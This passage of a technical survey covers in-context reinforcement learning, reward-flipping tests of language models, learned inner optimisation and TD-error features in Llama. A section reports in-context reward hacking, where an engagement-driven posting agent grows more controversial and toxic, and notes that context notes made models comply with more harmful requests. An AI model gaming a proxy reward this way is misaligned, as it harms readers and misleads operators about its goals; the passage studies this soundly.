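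*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a much larger system, AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained with the two loops in a simulated 3D world. The world has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, each with its own rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close. The team often hid these rules, so AdA had to experiment. AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks the team designed by hand, its scores rose about as quickly from attempt to attempt as those of human players. Humans could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required moving one object with another, which was extremely rare in the simulated world.

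### Language models that train across attempts

These networks could act only in the simulated worlds that their designers had built for them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the two loops to a language model, to their knowledge for the first time. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, in sessions of up to three attempts at the same puzzle. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong. The attempt and the reflection then stayed in the context for the next try. The training objective was

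R₁ + 0.6 R₂ + 0.36 R₃,

where R₁ to R₃ are the rewards from the three attempts. A first attempt that fails can therefore still earn credit if it helps a later one succeed.

The table compares this with the strongest ordinary training method tested, which rewards each attempt separately. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
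|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | separate attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | separate attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | separate attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

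In MineSweeper, the model trained across attempts did worse than the other model on the first try, failing 55.9% of boards. It then solved 40% of those failed boards (22.3% of all boards), while the other model solved only 6% of its failed boards on the second try.

These figures overstate the amount of learning, because a puzzle counts as solved once any attempt succeeds. A model that simply clicked somewhere else each time would also improve, and Jiang and colleagues found that the model trained across attempts did play more varied games. They got better evidence of learning by varying what the context kept. In Sokoban, a model that trained and played with only its reflections in context solved 56.4% of puzzles within three attempts, while one with only the raw record of its moves solved 34.8%. The content of the context therefore made a large difference, though the clearest test would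 be to wipe one trained model's context between attempts.

The training also helped with new kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues used a text game about household chores and left two kinds of chore out of the training. The model trained across attempts succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary method. At finding and placing two objects, the success rates were 50.2% and 36.0%, respectively.

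Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, put more weight on the end of the session. They scored each attempt by its improvement on the one before, so that over three attempts the scores add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

Using the same base model, they raised the success rate in WebShop from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% within five attempts, although each training session had only three.

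Yang and colleagues also trained the model to play games against opponents whose strategy stayed fixed for a session, without telling it which opponent it faced. This fits the causal definition well, because the opponent's strategy partly determines how a move affects the outcome. In noughts and crosses, the model reached a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 60.2% for the method of Jiang and colleagues and 41.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The results for a simplified form of poker were less informative, because the model and one with ordinary training both succeeded 65.6% of the time, and prompting without any training reached 64.8%.

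Researchers have begun to train robots in a similar way. *VLRLA* (2026) took 185 recordings of successful tasks, such as putting a power adapter on a green or a yellow plate, and removed the colour from the instructions. It then assembled the recordings into sessions in which a failure on one plate meant that the other was the target. The robot's model has to infer the colour from this feedback and remember it in later episodes. This requires only the simple strategy of staying with a plate after a success and switching after a failure.

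### When the payout changes partway

Nearly all of these networks trained on tasks that stayed the same throughout a session. They may therefore be slow to respond to a change partway, like the ten-trial program when the cheese moved after a long record. A simple learner shows how the delay arises. Suppose it starts by treating every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its estimate for an arm is then

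(1 + wins) / (2 + pulls),

which is 0.5 for an arm it has never tried. It always pulls the arm with the higher estimate. One arm has paid 9 times in 10, so its estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, and the other arm is untried. The first arm's payout rate now drops to 0.1. After n more pulls, its estimate is on average

(10 + 0.1n) / (12 + n).

At n = 10 this equals 11/22, or 0.5, so the untried arm looks better only after more than 10 pulls. If the bad arm had come at the start of a new session, its average estimate would have dropped to 1.1/3, or 0.37, after a single pull.

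The learner takes longer to switch when it has a longer record of success. After N pulls with a 90% success rate, it needs more than N further pulls, most of them unsuccessful, before it switches.

The learner's reasoning is sound if payout rates never change within a session, because old pulls are then as informative as new ones. Training on unchanging tasks favours weighing them equally. When Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on basic slot machines, they shuffled the order of the records, so training did not reward giving recent pulls more weight. A network can also make the opposite error and react too quickly to a few results. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on slot machines coped with sessions six times as long as those in training, but they could stop trying an arm too early after a few poor results. A model that no longer tries an arm gets no evidence if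 the arm later improves.

Training on changing tasks can produce a different kind of learner. Wang and colleagues trained a network on two-armed machines whose payout rates changed during the session, quickly in some sessions and slowly in others. The network had to work out from its rewards which kind of session it was in. It did better than both UCB and a rule that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payout. The best fixed fraction for these machines was one half, which would lower the estimate of 0.83 in the example to 0.47 on average after one pull at the new rate. The learner would then switch almost immediately, but one unlucky pull on a good arm would also make it switch, losing reward when nothing has changed.

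The network avoided much of this trade-off by adjusting its speed. When Wang and colleagues fitted the same kind of rule to its choices, the fraction was larger in sessions where the payouts changed quickly. The language models of Jiang and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues trained only on tasks and opponents that stayed fixed for a session, so they may need training on ones that change mid-session before they can adjust their speed this way.

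## Whether ordinary language models learn from reward in their context

Developers train ordinary language models to predict text and then to follow instructions, usually without trying to make them learn from reward in their context. The models may do so anyway, in which case the adaptation criterion could apply to everyday chatbots as well as specially trained networks. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their own earlier answers with a score for each, and concluded that reinforcement learning emerges while a model is in use. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, falsified the scores and found that a model improved almost as much as with the real ones.

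### Showing a model its own scores

Song and colleagues use a simple loop:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. A scoring program or a second model gives a number to the answer, or to each step of it.
3. The software adds the answer and its score to a record of all earlier attempts.
4. The software puts the task, the record and a short instruction into the context, and the model tries again.

The model is instructed either to give an answer completely different from every earlier one (exploration) or to use the earlier answers to score higher (exploitation). In one version the software alternates between the two, and in another the model picks. The record contains no comments on the answers, so the numerical scores are the only outside information about their quality.

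One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). GPT-4.1 played the game and, under a separate prompt, scored each step. It gave a 3 if 24 could certainly still be reached, a 1 if it probably could and a 0 if it could not. The table gives the share of puzzles solved after 50 attempts.

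| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Scores in context, software alternates the instruction | 90% |
| Scores in context, model picks the instruction | 84% |
| Best-of-N: independent attempts, no record | 49% |
| Self-Refine: the model comments on its own answers | 47% |
| Reflexion: the model writes reflections on its attempts | 44% |

More varied guesses alone could raise these figures, as with the puzzles of Jiang and colleagues. To check for this, Song and colleagues asked the model for a different answer each time without showing it any scores, and it did significantly worse than with the full method. Performance also dropped when they set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context.

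The advantage was smaller in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments in which a finished task earns 100 points and partial progress earns fewer. With GPT-4.1 mini, the best score so far averaged 88 with the alternating instruction, 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts. On problems from a student mathematics tournament, Qwen3-32B solved 33% with scores in its context and 23% with Reflexion, but the smaller Phi-4 solved 13% with either method.

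None of these tasks shows whether the model learned from its scores or just searched through answers it could have given anyway. Song and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write each abstract. They scored each attempt by ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, and Reflexion reached 0.46. With scores in its context, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

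This is the best evidence in the study, because the model had never seen the real abstracts and the scores were its only information about them. But recall doesn't penalise extra text, so a model can also raise its recall by writing longer abstracts, and it might write longer ones each round whatever the scores. A run with false scores would have ruled this out.

Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the rewards attached to earlier answers, which were all 1 in one prompt and randomly 1 or 10 in the other. Of 2,048 heads, 597 shifted their attention with the reward, 249 towards answers with high rewards and 348 towards answers with low ones. About 102 would be expected by chance alone. The rewards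 must have caused these shifts, since nothing else in the prompts differed. This doesn't establish whether the shifts changed what the model wrote, because a model can encode a fact without using it, as Lepori and colleagues have shown.

### Flipping rewards as a causal test

Suppose one program passes 90% of its tests and another passes 20%. To flip a reward r, Kwon and colleagues replace it with

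r′ = r_max + r_min − r,

so on a scale from 0 to 1 the good program now has a reward of 0.10 and the bad one a reward of 0.80.

In the causal definition's terms, the model's answer is the decision D, the reward is the candidate utility U, and Ũ is the rule that links the two. Flipping every reward in the record reverses that rule. Because the reversed rule covers all the attempts and the record reaches the model before it acts, this is a mechanism intervention that the model can respond to. If the model writes programs for the sake of the reward, it should now write programs that fail. Other changes to the record are different interventions on the same rule:

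| Rewards in the record | The rule Ũ | What a model that works only for reward should do |
|---|---|---|
| True | better answers earn more | improve |
| Flipped | better answers earn less | do worse than with no record |
| Random | answers don't affect reward | form no lasting preference |
| All zero | every answer earns the same | form no preference |

Setting the rewards to zero is a weaker test than flipping them. If performance drops when all rewards are zero, it could mean that the model had been using the original rewards, or that a long list of apparent failures disrupts it in some other way. If the model deliberately starts writing bad programs after a flip, that is much harder to explain unless it is using the rewards.

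Even this wouldn't establish a terminal edge. As with the carried mouse, the response would also have to disappear when the software discards each answer and scores a randomly drawn one instead, and neither study tested whether it does.

A model that ignores flipped rewards could still be pursuing something else. If a user asks for working code, the model may aim at working code and treat a score of 0.10 on an obviously correct program as a mistake. Its utility would then depend on whether the program works, and the score would only be evidence about that, which the model can overrule. The flip therefore tests only whether the model pursues the reported reward.

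### Improvement with false rewards

Kwon and colleagues studied the simplest form of the method, in which the context contains raw attempts and their scores but no reflections or summaries. They tested it on ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each Python problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and the rewards in its context were true, flipped, random or missing.

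In all four conditions, the model did clearly better than it did without a record. On the Python problems, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones, but a model working only for reward should have done far worse. It scored only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points higher on these problems with true rewards than with random or missing ones, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, the estimates are very uncertain. For one comparison, the 95% interval runs from 5.6 points in favour of missing rewards to 13 points in favour of true ones, so true rewards may still help moderately.

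In a second experiment, six models each saw a fixed record of five attempts, so that only the rewards differed between conditions. In 213 of the 360 problem-model pairs, the record with true rewards did not improve on answering without a record. In another 133, it helped, but random or flipped rewards helped at least as much. True rewards did better than no record, random rewards and flipped rewards in only 14 pairs.

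The figure of 14 out of 360 overstates the evidence against learning from reward. Only 147 pairs showed any improvement, and the rest can't show what causes it, so the relevant share is 14 out of 147, or about 10%. If rewards made no difference, true rewards would still produce the best result of the three conditions by chance in at least a third of those pairs, or about 49. The actual number is so much lower that many results were probably ties, which Kwon and colleagues counted as insensitivity to reward. If a model solves a problem equally often under all three conditions, that doesn't show what it would do where rewards could help.

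Their measurements of copying are more precise. For an earlier attempt τ, they calculated

Δ = log P(τ | record with τ) − log P(τ | record without τ),

averaged over the tokens of τ. This is how much likelier Qwen-3.5-9B becomes to write the attempt again because the attempt is in its context. For the worst attempt in a record without rewards, Δ was 0.416, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable. It fell to 0.360 when the record gave the true rewards, and rose to 0.474 when a false reward marked this attempt as the best. Both changes are in the direction that learning from reward predicts. The larger is 0.058, or 14% of 0.416, and on this basis Kwon and colleagues call the effect of reward small. The distance between the true and the false label is 0.114, or 27%, which is arguably the better measure of what reversing a reward does. On either measure, having the attempt in the context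 matters much more than its score.

The programs the model wrote followed the same pattern. Without a record, 16% of them happened to match one of the stored attempts. With a record and true rewards, 30.5% did, and marking every attempt as a total failure lowered this only to about 27%. Explicitly telling the model to try something different left the rate at 30%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record had a far larger effect. The model then copied that attempt at least 13% of the time, up from 3%.

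However, copying can be part of learning. A programmer who fixes one wrong line in a failed program keeps nearly all of its text. That would raise Δ for the failed attempt, even though it's a sensible response to a low score.

The content of the attempts also mattered little, as long as they came from the same problem. The average score on one set of Python problems was 0.245 with intact attempts, 0.243 after Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines in the middle, and 0.251 after they mixed lines from different attempts, which usually produced code that wouldn't run. The score fell to 0.122 when the attempts were for a different problem. Kwon and colleagues compare this with the random-label results of Min and colleagues, and conclude that the supposed reinforcement learning is ordinary in-context learning with a reward written beside each example.

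Two of their side experiments suggest that this conclusion depends on how the model receives and processes the reward. When they replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", the model did noticeably worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought about the record before answering, it copied the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% when it answered directly. There was no version with thoughts but without rewards, so the model may have recognised the better program without using the scores.

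### How far the two studies disagree

The titles suggest a flat contradiction, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for the main results | open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, small and mid-range commercial ones |
| Tasks | number puzzles, short stories, ScienceWorld, mathematics, unseen abstracts | Python problems, ScienceWorld |
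| Usual measure | best result so far | score of each attempt |
| False rewards | all zero | flipped, random, all zero (for copying only) |

A best-so-far score favours varied answers. If a record full of zeros makes a model's answers less varied, its best result will be worse even if its average answer is as good as before. Song and colleagues' zero-reward test therefore can't separate learning from variety as well as their test on unseen abstracts can.

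Task difficulty may matter even more. A model that already knows how to write a given Python function needs only a reminder of what the answer looks like, and any attempt can provide one. It can't work out the wording of an unseen abstract from such a reminder. Kwon and colleagues similarly suggest that the method succeeds mainly when the model could already produce a good answer.

The lack of written reasoning is another likely cause of the weak effect. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues limited Qwen-3.5-9B to 32 tokens per step and told it to give an action with no explanation, so it couldn't write out what the rewards implied. The wording of the prompt is a less likely cause, because they report the same weak effect when they told the model to explore, exploit or reason about rewards. They acknowledge that other prompts might work better, that they tested no model known to have over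 100 billion parameters, and that their conclusion doesn't cover reflections or networks trained for in-context reinforcement learning.

In the copying experiment, changing a reward slightly changed what the model was likely to write. The all-zero test of Song and colleagues also changed their models' behaviour. Any change in policy is enough for an arrow in the causal definition, so both studies found signs of one. They disagree about how strong it is, which matters a great deal for prediction because a model that responds weakly to reward will mostly repeat what is in its context, including its failures.

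### Slot machines and nonsense words

A slot machine with unfamiliar arms removes one source of confusion, since the model can learn which arm is good only from the payouts. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues found that language models rarely explored such machines robustly, according to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026). Their most successful prompt gave the model the average reward of each arm instead of the raw list of pulls, so the software did part of the learning. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often settled early on a worse arm unless the prompt told them to explore. *When Greedy Wins* concludes from the earlier work that models can learn to explore simple machines, but explore poorly in complex settings without careful prompts.

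Newer models do better at the simple version, as long as the names of the arms mean nothing. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a machine whose arms always paid 75, 50 and 25. They measured regret, the reward lost relative to the best arm, on a scale where choosing the worst arm every time scores 1. A player who tries each arm once and then keeps to the best for the rest of ten turns has a regret of

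(0 + 25 + 50) / (10 × 50) = 0.15.

When the names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 or 0.16, as good as the standard method UCB. OLMo-3.1-32B scored between 0.29 and 0.47.

Austin and colleagues then called the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest". Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00, while Gemini's stayed below 0.30. A regret of 1.00 means that OLMo practically never tried an arm other than "Highest", and it never pulled the arm that paid 75. A model can therefore fail to respond to rewards because its expectations stop it from trying the arms that would provide them.

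They also lowered all the payouts by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change which arm is best or the gaps between the arms, so a player interested only in earning more has no reason to behave differently once it has tried all three. But the models explored much more when payouts were negative. Their policy responds to the rule for rewards, but partly out of a habit of switching away from any negative payout. An experimenter who tested only for a response to the rule could mistake this habit for the pursuit of reward.

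Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, come closest to a fair test of flipped rewards. Their models saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $5 or $25, and a wrong one earned nothing. Occasionally, without notice, the correct answer for every word switched to the opposite side. A player that understands this needs only one unrewarded answer to reverse its choices for all four words, including those that haven't come up since the switch.

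Zeng and Wang counted the sessions in which a player, after its first mistake, got the next word right more often than chance would allow. Open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families did so in 16% of sessions. Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so more often, and humans did so most often. Larger open models succeeded in more sessions than smaller ones. In the successful sessions, the models' accuracy jumped from almost zero to about 80% after one mistake. Part of that jump is guaranteed, because Zeng and Wang selected these sessions by accuracy on that same trial. In the other sessions, the models recovered slowly, one word at a time.

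Frozen models reverse their choices when the rewards reverse, usually slowly and sometimes at once. Prior knowledge doesn't easily explain this, because the words they choose between are meaningless. Nor does copying, because just after a switch, nearly all the choices in the record are ones that are no longer rewarded. But training on reversal tasks doesn't guarantee this ability. Centaur, a model of human choices, had a reversal task with several switches in its training data, yet its response to a reversal in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* was weak and erratic.

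### An experiment that could decide

One experiment could settle the disagreement by testing the same small and very large models on the same tasks, both with and without written reasoning. The tasks would need to be hard enough that a model could keep improving over many attempts. The model should also have no prior bias about which answers are good, as with the nonsense words, so that flipping the reward changes the rule instead of looking like an error.

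For each model, the experimenter would build up separate records under true, flipped and constant rewards, and then score single attempts by the original rule. Writing S for the average score, the predictions are

- for a model that works for the reward: S_true > S_constant > S_flipped;
- for a model that copies whatever is in its context: S_true = S_constant = S_flipped.

A mixture of the two would fall in between. The gap between S_true and S_flipped would measure how much the reward contributes, and swapping the records between conditions would show whether that gap comes from the rewards or from the different attempts that accumulate under each rule.

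Both studies left out the last step, which is to tell the model that the software now ignores its answer and scores a random one, and to build up a record in which this is true. If the model still preferred the answers that used to be rewarded, its preference would be a habit. If the preference disappeared, and came back when the answers counted again, the arrow from reward to policy would pass the test for a terminal edge.

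### When the reward is only a stand-in

A model that does respond to reward in its context can cause harm if the reward is a poor measure of what people want. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. For example, an agent that writes social media posts and sees how much engagement each one got may, without any retraining, make later posts more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

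The experiments of Song and colleagues shared some of these features, because in several of them one model both wrote the answers and scored them. The scores were mostly an adequate stand-in for quality. In the Game of 24, the model saw only its own estimates of whether 24 was still within reach, and it solved more puzzles. In creative writing, it saw coherence scores from GPT-4.1, and its texts still beat Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons in a separate evaluation. A problem is most likely with the unseen abstracts, since padding could raise the score without making an abstract more accurate.

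Flipping the rewards would be useful here too, because a model's posts can become more extreme for reasons unrelated to engagement. Kwon and colleagues found that a model tends to reproduce what is in its context, and a slight exaggeration in each round would add up. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless notes in the context made models comply with more harmful requests, with no reward involved. An operator could reverse the engagement figures the agent sees and check how its posts change. If they become milder, the agent is working towards engagement and needs a better measure of success. If they still become more extreme, changing the measure won't help, and the operator should limit how many of its old posts the agent can read.

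## Evidence of optimisation algorithms inside trained networks

Flipping the rewards in a model's context can show that its choices depend on reward, but not how it uses reward to choose. The model might copy the earlier answer with the highest reward, or it might have learned a general procedure for working out what succeeds, which would also work in situations that training never covered. A model of either kind could pass many of the same behavioural tests before a new situation revealed the difference, so researchers have also looked at the computation inside the network.

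### Optimising and being optimised

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimiser. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. This definition depends on a system's internal structure, whereas Kenton and colleagues define an agent by what it would do if its actions had different effects.

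Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If the trained network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta"). They stress that the mesa-optimiser is the network itself, not a second agent hidden inside it. A plainer name for what such a network does is learned inner optimisation.

The two searches can have different objectives. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The objective of training, called the base objective, is to reach doors. If the network plans its routes, it might plan them to reach red things, which would be its mesa-objective. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would then plan an efficient route to the furniture.

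Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective as the objective an observer would infer from what a system does. By this definition, even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The behavioural objective of AlphaGo's policy network would be to win at go, whether or not the network searches for anything.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The best-understood candidate for learned inner optimisation fits a straight line to the examples in its context, a much simpler task than planning a route. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can fit the line in one step.

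Suppose the context holds N examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, followed by a new input x_q (the query) whose label the network has to predict. A simple learner would predict Wx for any input x and adjust W to make the average squared error on the examples small:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent changes W in the direction that reduces the error fastest, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η:

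ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If W starts at zero, the first step gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q).

An attention layer computes something very similar. It derives a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each example and a query vector q from the new input. In linear attention, a simplified form, the output is

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q),

so each example contributes its value in proportion to how well its key matches the query. If the layer's weights make kᵢ = xᵢ, vᵢ = yᵢ and q = x_q, and scale the result by η/N, the output is exactly the prediction above.

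With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.4, the layer returns

(0.4/2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6,

which is right, because each label is twice its input. If the labels in the context become −2 and −4, the same layer returns −6 with the same weights.

One step gives the exact answer here because the learning rate happens to suit these two examples. With (1, 2) and (−1, −2) instead, one step gives 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, although the rule is the same and the correct answer is still 6. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so a second step would bring the prediction to 3.84 and a third to about 4.7. A network can carry out these extra steps in later layers.

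Whether a single step counts as optimisation is debatable. The formula is also a sum of the labels, weighted by how similar each example is to the query, which would not normally be called a search. The layer does not compare candidates or compute the squared error. A stack of layers that repeatedly improves one estimate comes closer to meeting the strict definition of Hubinger and colleagues, though it too may represent its objective only indirectly.

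### What small trained networks compute

A layer that can take a gradient step won't necessarily learn to take one. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer, only for accurate prediction, on a stream of random regression problems, most with ten examples whose inputs were lists of ten numbers. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights were also almost identical to weights built by hand to perform that step, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer's errors grew in the same way as those of gradient descent.

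Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent run for as many steps as they had layers. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps matched these networks closely. The match was weaker for networks with standard attention, which most language models use. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that their findings might explain only a limited part of in-context learning, since they had studied small networks and simple problems.

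These networks trained directly on learning from examples, whereas language models train on predicting the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to that case with sequences of numbers in which a hidden rule produced each observation from the one before. A network can predict the next observation s well only if it works out the rule for the sequence in front of it. The proposed inner objective at step t is

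L_t(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_{k+1} − Φs_k‖²,

summed over the observations so far, where Φ is the network's running estimate of the rule.

To take a gradient step on this objective, a layer needs each observation paired with the previous one, but the input supplies them separately. The theory therefore predicts that early layers will pair them. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple decoders trained to read information from a network's internal values. A probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50. They concluded that later layers use these pairs for gradient-based learning. They call the mechanism a mesa-optimiser because it came from training and not from the network's design.

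Other researchers agree that small transformers fit a model to their context but disagree about the algorithm. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the data satisfy a certain condition. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which uses the error's curvature as well as its slope. In the example with (1, 2) and (−1, −2), Newton's method, the simplest of this kind, reaches the correct prediction of 6 in one step, where gradient descent reached 2.4. The two proposals therefore predict different rates of improvement from layer to layer, even if a deep enough network ends up with the same answer under both.

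### The objection from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this research mostly shows what transformers can do. A transformer with certain weights can simulate gradient descent, but this doesn't imply that a model trained on ordinary text has such weights.

They first compared the hand-built weights with real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its weight matrices to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also needs the factor η/N, which depends on the number of examples, but doesn't explain how a model would obtain it.

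Shen and colleagues' second argument is that a model running this algorithm would ignore the order of its examples, because the sum in the prediction formula is the same whether (1, 2) or (2, 4) comes first. They gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news stories in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more with the order than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with fine-tuning methods that are sensitive to order.

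They also compared the ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning with the ten most likely after fine-tuning on the same examples. These lists overlapped less than the lists from in-context learning with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news stories, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, while in-context learning reached about 69% with only a few.

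This is strong evidence against the claim that prompting a model has the same effect as fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against the inner learner that von Oswald and colleagues describe, because that learner adjusts a small temporary model held in the network's activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning one matrix in one layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible part of the network. The order effect is harder to reconcile with such a learner, although a language model could still combine something like a gradient step with other mechanisms that depend on position. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

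### A context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding text to a transformer's context has exactly the same effect on its output as leaving the text out and changing some of its weights. This appears at first to support the gradient-descent account.

In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a small network whose first operation is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the attention output for a token x without the context, and A(C, x) the output with the context C. The smallest change of weights that has the same effect as the context is

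ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W = 2, A(x) = 3 and A(C, x) = 4.5. The context raises the output from 2 × 3 = 6 to 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1.5 × 3/9 = 1, and adding this to W produces the same output without the context, since (2 + 1) × 3 = 9.

The model never computes ΔW. ΔW also depends on the token. If another token has A(x) = 1 and A(C, x) = 4, the same context gives ΔW = 6, so no single set of new weights can replace the context exactly. Dherin and colleagues approximated one in a small network, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more tokens.

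They also show that if the context arrives one token at a time, the successive implied weight changes have the form of gradient descent. But they point out that this follows from the algebra, because one can write any sequence of weight changes as gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't be evidence that training has produced an optimiser. Better evidence comes from their experiment on linear regression, where the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, though this was again a small network on a simple problem.

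The theorem removes one objection to calling frozen models adaptive, namely that a system with fixed weights can't adapt. The same outputs can be described exactly either by fixed weights with a context or by changed weights without one, so a verdict on agency shouldn't depend on which description we choose. But the theorem doesn't show that any frozen model adapts to anything, because a line of irrelevant text also amounts to a change of weights.

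Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend this work from labels to scores by studying models that see their own earlier answers with a score for each, as in Song and colleagues' experiments. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward it received. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that an attention layer with particular weights can combine earlier answers in a similar way, so that answers with higher scores have more influence. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and Shen and colleagues' objection also applies here. If pretrained models did this to any great extent, false scores should have harmed the models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments more than they did.

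### Reward prediction errors in Llama

Reinforcement learning algorithms often learn from the difference between what they expected and what happened. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures this at every step, including steps that earn nothing:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player values going left at 5. It goes left, earns nothing, and arrives somewhere with an option worth 8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, so the player should raise its estimate for going left.

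In principle, a transformer can do temporal difference (TD) learning on the experience recorded in its context. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a construction in which each layer performs one round of TD updates on that record. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, an ordinary language model. The model played a game with two choices per episode. The first choice led to one of two places and earned nothing, and the second earned a reward. After seven episodes of random choices, the model made its own and often found the best strategy. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

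Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal values as a combination of a few active features. In the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, they found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the TD errors of a standard learning algorithm fitted to the model's choices. Its activity jumped when the rewards changed partway through a run and when the first choice began to lead to a different place.

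They then set this one feature to zero before every choice. The model earned significantly less, and its choices fitted the learning algorithm less well. For comparison, they switched off the feature in the same block that had the weakest correlation with TD errors, and this didn't worsen the fit.

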